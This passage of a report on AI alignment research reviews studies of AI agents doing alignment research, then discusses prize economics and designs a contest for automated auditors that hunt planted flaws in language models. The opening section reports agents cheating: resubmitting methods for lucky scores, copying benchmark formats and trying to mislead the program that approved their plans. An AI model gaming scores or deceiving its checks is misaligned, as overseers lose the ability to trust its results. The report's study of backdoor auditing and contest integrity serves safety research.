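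The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods the researchers selected for further testing mostly did well in conversations of one, three and five turns with an AI auditor, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. These results are the best evidence of transfer in this section, although every test was artificial, and a model might recognise that.

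The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to write down an idea, and the agents beat the best of these on all seven failures covered. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

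Agents were found to have cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true number may be higher, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did the research and confirmed the suspected cases. The agents that wrote satisfiability solvers faced a stricter test, because a clever explanation doesn't affect a proof checker's result.

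Optimising a score doesn't always make agents cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents rewrote their own working methods and the researchers kept the versions with the best grades. The later versions cheated less on separate programming tasks, which were not alignment tasks, though it is unclear which changes were responsible. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) treats the temptation to cheat as part of the test, since an automatically scored research task can measure an agent's honesty as well as its skill.

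The agents also tended to converge on similar methods. On flattery, 98% of the methods in the study by Chen and colleagues trained the model on its own corrected answers, which is the dominant approach in the literature. Wen and colleagues prevented this convergence by giving each agent a different starting direction, which also raised the score. In the later study, starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference.

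In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised that version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The same kind of audit guided the search and measured the result, so the score may overstate the improvement. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains last through a long period of further training on other tasks. An agent's method would count as real help if it still worked after that training, on failures that no benchmark yet covers.

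## How to design an alignment or verification competition

Prizes are usually a small part of what a competition costs. *Practical issues* (Richard, Blum and colleagues, 2024), a guide for organisers, breaks down the budget of a 2020 contest on running power grids, which lasted four months and had 300 participants. The contest cost about €390,000, of which only €30,000 went on prizes, travel and a conference. The rest paid for data, engineering and scientific expertise. A safety group could spend the same money on its own research, so it should first ask whether a competition would achieve more.

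### What economists know about prizes

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) found little empirical evidence on the question. Some of the best comes from *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), which compared awards for farm machinery at the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England with British patents for the same kinds of machine. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards at these shows.

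A simple comparison could mislead because the society may have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing. From 1856 to 1872, however, it rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle. Waves of invention are unlikely to have followed the same cycle, so these years come closest to an experiment.

In those years, each additional gold medal on offer came with 12% to 16% more patents in its category, and 23% more patents that inventors later paid to renew, which suggests that the renewed patents were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1%. The evidence is not very strong, though. The result for renewed patents weakened once the researchers accounted for prize money, and over longer periods they found no clear effect on patents.

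Inventors may also have moved to the prize categories from other work. The 2011 working paper concluded that this shift could not explain the increase, but in the published article of the same title, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) say that the shift explains part of the increase.

Khan's *Prestige and Profit* is more pessimistic about the prizes of another British institution, the Royal Society of Arts. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually ignored them and took out patents instead. The society eventually called its efforts "futile" and blamed its own hostility to patents. The agricultural society let entrants hold patents, which may be why its prizes worked better. An alignment contest should likewise let entrants publish and sell what they develop.

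The agricultural society's cash awards covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but winners could advertise the society's approval. Reputation seems to matter in modern contests too. According to ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, most teams enter verification competitions for an objective comparison, visibility, publications and support for grant applications. Organisers with a limited budget should therefore probably fund a trustworthy test before larger prizes.

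Organizers also have to decide how many entrants to admit. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied 9,661 programming contests on 645 problems. The contest site, TopCoder, split programmers into groups, mostly of 15 to 20, and gave several groups the same problem. The mean score was 283, and each additional competitor lowered a group's average by about 4.6 points, probably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win.

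Each additional competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points when a problem belonged to one area of programming and had a standard solution, but raised it by 2.2 points when the problem combined several areas. If nobody knows which approach will work, another entrant may try something the others missed. The 2.2-point gain is small and comes from short programming tasks, but it supports open entry for alignment problems. Additional entrants help less in a verification contest where everyone refines the same method.

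### Wait for a problem statement, or force one

Kudymowa and colleagues conclude that prizes work well when the goal is clear and the path to it is unknown. In alignment, the goal itself is often unclear. If researchers disagree about what counts as deception, the organisers' definition may become the field's definition merely because a ranking is attached to it. In their report on Dagstuhl Seminar 25441, a 2025 meeting of people who run solver competitions, Fichte and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on the "best" result can narrow people's ideas of what progress should look like. Unclear conditions also cause disputes. John Harrison solved the longitude problem in the 1750s, but a bitter argument over the terms of the £20,000 prize lasted until 1773.

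The case against waiting is that researchers may never agree on a problem statement without a deadline. For example, solvers for answer set programming, which describes problems as logical rules, used incompatible input languages and had no common test problems until competitions pushed developers towards a standard. The Model Counting Competition, which began in 2020, similarly brought together scattered work on counting the solutions of a logical formula.

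However, researchers in both fields already knew what a correct answer was. They lacked a common format and a reason to compare their programs. Those gaps are much easier to fix than a disagreement over what deception means, so these successes are only weak evidence that a contest can settle one.

Organisers could run a cheap trial to decide whether a task is ready for a contest. They would write the task description, collect 30 sample findings and ask two independent panels which ones count. If the panels agree on nearly all of them, the task is ready. If they disagree on ten, the money would be better spent on a workshop about those ten. "Find the flaw that somebody planted in this model" would probably pass this trial, while "find out whether this model is aligned" would not.

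### A contest for automated auditors

Suppose a safety institute wants to know which methods are best at finding hidden flaws in language models. Entrants submit automated auditors, programs that examine a model and report how likely it is to have a flaw and what the flaw is. Human teams could take part separately, but they couldn't examine enough models for a reliable ranking. The table shows the main design choices and the main basis for each.

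| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the flaws | Three outside groups using different training methods | Evidence |
| Flaw types in the final | None that entrants have practised on | Evidence |
| Clean models | About half | Judgment |
| Size of the final | About 300 models | Calculation |
| Computing budget | The same for every auditor | Judgment |
| Proof of a finding | A description that predicts new behaviour | Judgment |
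| Scoring of probabilities | Squared error | Mathematics and judgment |
| Test of transfer | One year later | Judgment |
| Retirement | After three annual rounds | Judgment |

### Making the models

The people who make the flawed models should not enter the contest or share their methods with entrants. The institute needs several groups to make the models, so that the flaws come from different training methods. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the training method behind a flaw can more than halve an auditor's success rate. If all the models were made with one method, the contest would largely measure how well entrants had learned to recognise it.

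Each flawed model has one bad habit, such as flattering users or favouring a certain company's products, and the institute has to check that the habit is there. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their models in 50 scenarios and compared the results with the original model's. Organisers should also expect to make more models than they use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, lists 19,264 models in the programme's datasets. The team left out another 28,235 because they were not accurate enough or were not needed.

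Entrants practise on 100 labelled models with 20 types of flaw, and the final uses 50 other types. Malte Helmert told the Dagstuhl seminar that in planning competitions, where programs work out sequences of actions, a type of problem is "effectively burned" once it is public. After the final, the institute also runs each auditor on the practice models to check for overfitting, as the TrojAI organisers did with detectors.

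An auditing competition needs clean models as well as flawed ones, because without them an auditor could score well by calling every model flawed. False alarms were a major problem in TrojAI, where detectors often flagged a model's ordinary errors as planted ones. The clean models also need the same kind of additional training as the flawed ones, but on something harmless, such as a preference for metric units. Otherwise an auditor could succeed just by noticing that somebody had retrained the model.

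The institute decides by a separate coin toss whether each model will be flawed, so entrants who know the method still cannot work out the last few answers from the others. Making about half the models flawed gives good estimates of both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, but that share is unrealistic. If an auditor flags 75% of flawed models and 10% of clean ones, about 88% of the models it flags in the contest will be flawed. If only one model in 100 were flawed, that figure would be about 7%. The institute should therefore publish the detection and false-alarm rates separately.

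Some models will have flaws that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models can pick up exploitable weaknesses from their training data, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. If an auditor finds a real flaw in a supposedly clean model, the institute should leave that model out of everyone's score and recognise the discovery with a separate award.

### How many models the final needs

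Suppose one auditor finds 60% of planted flaws in the long run and another finds 75%. With 20 flawed models they would find 12 and 15 on average, but about one time in five the weaker auditor would do at least as well as the stronger. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the institute needs roughly

n = 7.85 · v / d²

flawed models. Here d is the difference between the detection rates, 0.15, and v is the variance of the gap between the two auditors' results on a single model. The number 7.85 follows from the choice of 80% and 5%. If one auditor's successes tell us nothing about the other's, then

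v = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.4275

and n is about 150. Auditors usually find many of the same flaws, which makes them easier to compare. If the stronger one alone finds 20% of the flaws and the weaker one alone finds 5%, v falls to 0.2275 and 80 flawed models are enough.

Repeating a type of flaw, by contrast, raises the number of flawed models needed, because an auditor that finds the flaw in one model will tend to find it in the others. With three models per type and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the number rises by 40%, to 112 if the auditors overlap as in the example and 210 if their successes are unrelated. A final with 300 models, about half of them flawed, is therefore big enough in the first case but too small in the second. In either case, the institute should publish margins of error and treat close results as ties.

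Few existing tests of language models are this large. The test sets in TrojAI's three language model rounds had 12, 21 and 136 models. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 habits among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Repeating the runs reduces the role of luck on any one model but can't make up for the small number of habits.

### Access, computing power and evidence

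TrojAI's entrants sent their programs to the organisers, who ran them on hidden models without internet access. A separate server with a few public models let teams find technical faults first. The same arrangement would suit the institute, which could host a few language models inside the closed network for the auditors to use. Entrants then couldn't copy the test models or send them elsewhere for analysis.

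Every auditor gets the same amount of computing time per model. The right amount is a matter of judgment, since a low limit rules out some promising methods and a high one is expensive for the organisers. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted better access for teams with little computing power. Richard and colleagues say that cloud companies donate computing time fairly readily, and that some contests hold a preliminary round to keep the final affordable.

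The institute publishes one ranking for auditors that can only talk to a model and another for those that can also read its internal activity. Outside inspectors may only be allowed to talk to the model, so they could not tell from a combined ranking which auditor to use.

An auditor that reports a flaw must describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues let their auditor make ten guesses, which is reasonable for comparing tools, but few companies could follow up ten suspicions about every model. The institute therefore accepts only one description. People who don't know the answer then use it to write 40 new prompts, of which 20 should bring out the flaw and 20 should not. The finding counts if the bad behaviour appears in, say, 15 of the first 20 and two of the second.

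This makes it hard to get credit for a single strange input that forces a bad output, which was how entrants in the 2023 trojan contest earned most of their points. The same procedure also works for flaws that nobody planted. It is still a proposal, so the institute should try it on the practice models first. It may, for example, give too much credit to vague descriptions such as "the model is sometimes unhelpful", which will be true of many answers.

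### Scoring probability reports

An auditor also reports a probability p that the model is flawed. It scores

1 − (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the model is flawed and 0 if it is clean. This is the Brier score turned round, so that higher is better.

Suppose an auditor has good reason to think that a model is flawed with a probability of 70%. If it reports 70%, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79

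If it exaggerates and reports 100%, it expects only 0.70. If it plays safe and reports 50%, it expects 0.75. In general, an auditor whose true estimate is q expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so an honest report always gives the highest expected score.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible reward exaggeration. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between p and x, an auditor that is 70% confident would average 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. AUROC, which TrojAI has used to rank detectors, depends only on the order of the reports, so an auditor that gives 51% to every flawed model and 50% to every clean one gets a perfect score.

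Huster and colleagues also report cross-entropy, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Like the squared rule, it rewards honesty, but it penalizes overconfidence more heavily. An auditor that gives a flawed model only a 0.1% chance of being flawed loses ten times as much as one that says 50%, compared with four times as much under the squared rule. Cross-entropy is the better choice if false reassurance would be disastrous, but a single bad answer could decide the ranking. The institute's choice of the squared rule is a judgment about that trade-off.

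Honesty maximises the expected score, but not always the chance of coming first. If only the winner gets a prize, a team in third place may do better by exaggerating and hoping to be lucky. The institute can reduce this temptation by giving an award to every auditor above a set standard. The farm shows offer some support, since doubling the number of cash prizes came with 23% more entrants, while larger prizes did not attract more. But the question is still open, as Kudymowa and colleagues think a single prize is likely to work better in some settings.

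### Rules for entrants and organisers

Panellists at the Dagstuhl seminar expected AI-written solvers to become a concern and generally preferred special tracks to bans. In a contest for automated auditors, nearly every entry will involve AI, so a separate track would make little sense. Entrants should instead disclose which models they used, how many hours people worked on the entry and how many versions they tried.

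Organisers should strictly limit the number of scored attempts. *Towards impactful challenges* (Marot, Rousseau and Xu, 2023) describes an entrant who wrote a script that submitted slightly altered entries five times a day, the most the site allowed. The entrant reached first place on the public leaderboard by luck and fell to seventh on the hidden data. The organisers learned about the script only from the entrant's blog. An AI agent could do this far more systematically, so the institute shows scores only on practice models and runs each auditor once in the final.

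Entrants often know best which flaws are worth testing, but they could also propose flaws that suit their own auditor. So they may suggest types of flaw, but the outside groups choose among the suggestions and build the models. Models in the final that are based on an entrant's suggestion don't count towards that entrant's score. Judges may not enter, a rule CASP also applies to its assessors. Sponsoring companies get no early access to the test models. Richard and colleagues add that organisers should write down in advance how they will handle appeals, exclusions and fraud.

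Winners have to publish their code under an open licence before they receive a prize. Marot and colleagues note that organisers can't enforce this on other participants, and recommend giving all participants a short questionnaire in the last days of the contest, before people move on. The institute should use it to ask what didn't work, and should publish every finalist's results even if a team would rather withdraw.

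Publishing everything would carry some risk, because a recipe for flaws that no auditor can find would also help a saboteur. The planted flaws should be harmless, such as a preference for an invented brand, and the institute can delay publishing the training recipes for flaws that every auditor missed. Other researchers can't check or build on those recipes until they are published. There is no good evidence on how long the delay should be, so a small independent committee should decide.

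### Testing transfer and retiring the task

A year after the final, the institute runs the five best auditors again, unchanged. The first test uses a different family of language models, with flaws planted by new people. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods for one type of AI often failed on another, so performance is likely to drop. Users could judge from the size of the drop how far to trust the ranking.

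The second test uses early versions of commercial models in which the developer later discovered a real problem. The auditors must not have access to anything written after the discovery. The institute then compares the auditors' findings with what the developer's ordinary tests found at similar cost. There may be only ten such cases, too few to rank anyone, but even two or three early discoveries would be better evidence of usefulness than a high score on planted flaws.

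The institute reserves a third of the prize money for auditors that pass these tests, and announces the pass mark before the contest starts. Similarly, in 1877 the agricultural society's judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine.

The rules also end the competition after three annual rounds. By the 1870s the agricultural society saw that progress on some machines had levelled off. It partly blamed its fixed rotation, which gave every category a turn whether or not it needed one, and abandoned the rotation. Three rounds is a guess at how long the task will stay useful. The institute should stop sooner if the best auditors find nearly all the flaws, or if they fail the transfer tests two years in a row. It can then release the remaining models as a public benchmark,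 with a warning that developers may already have trained newer auditors on them.
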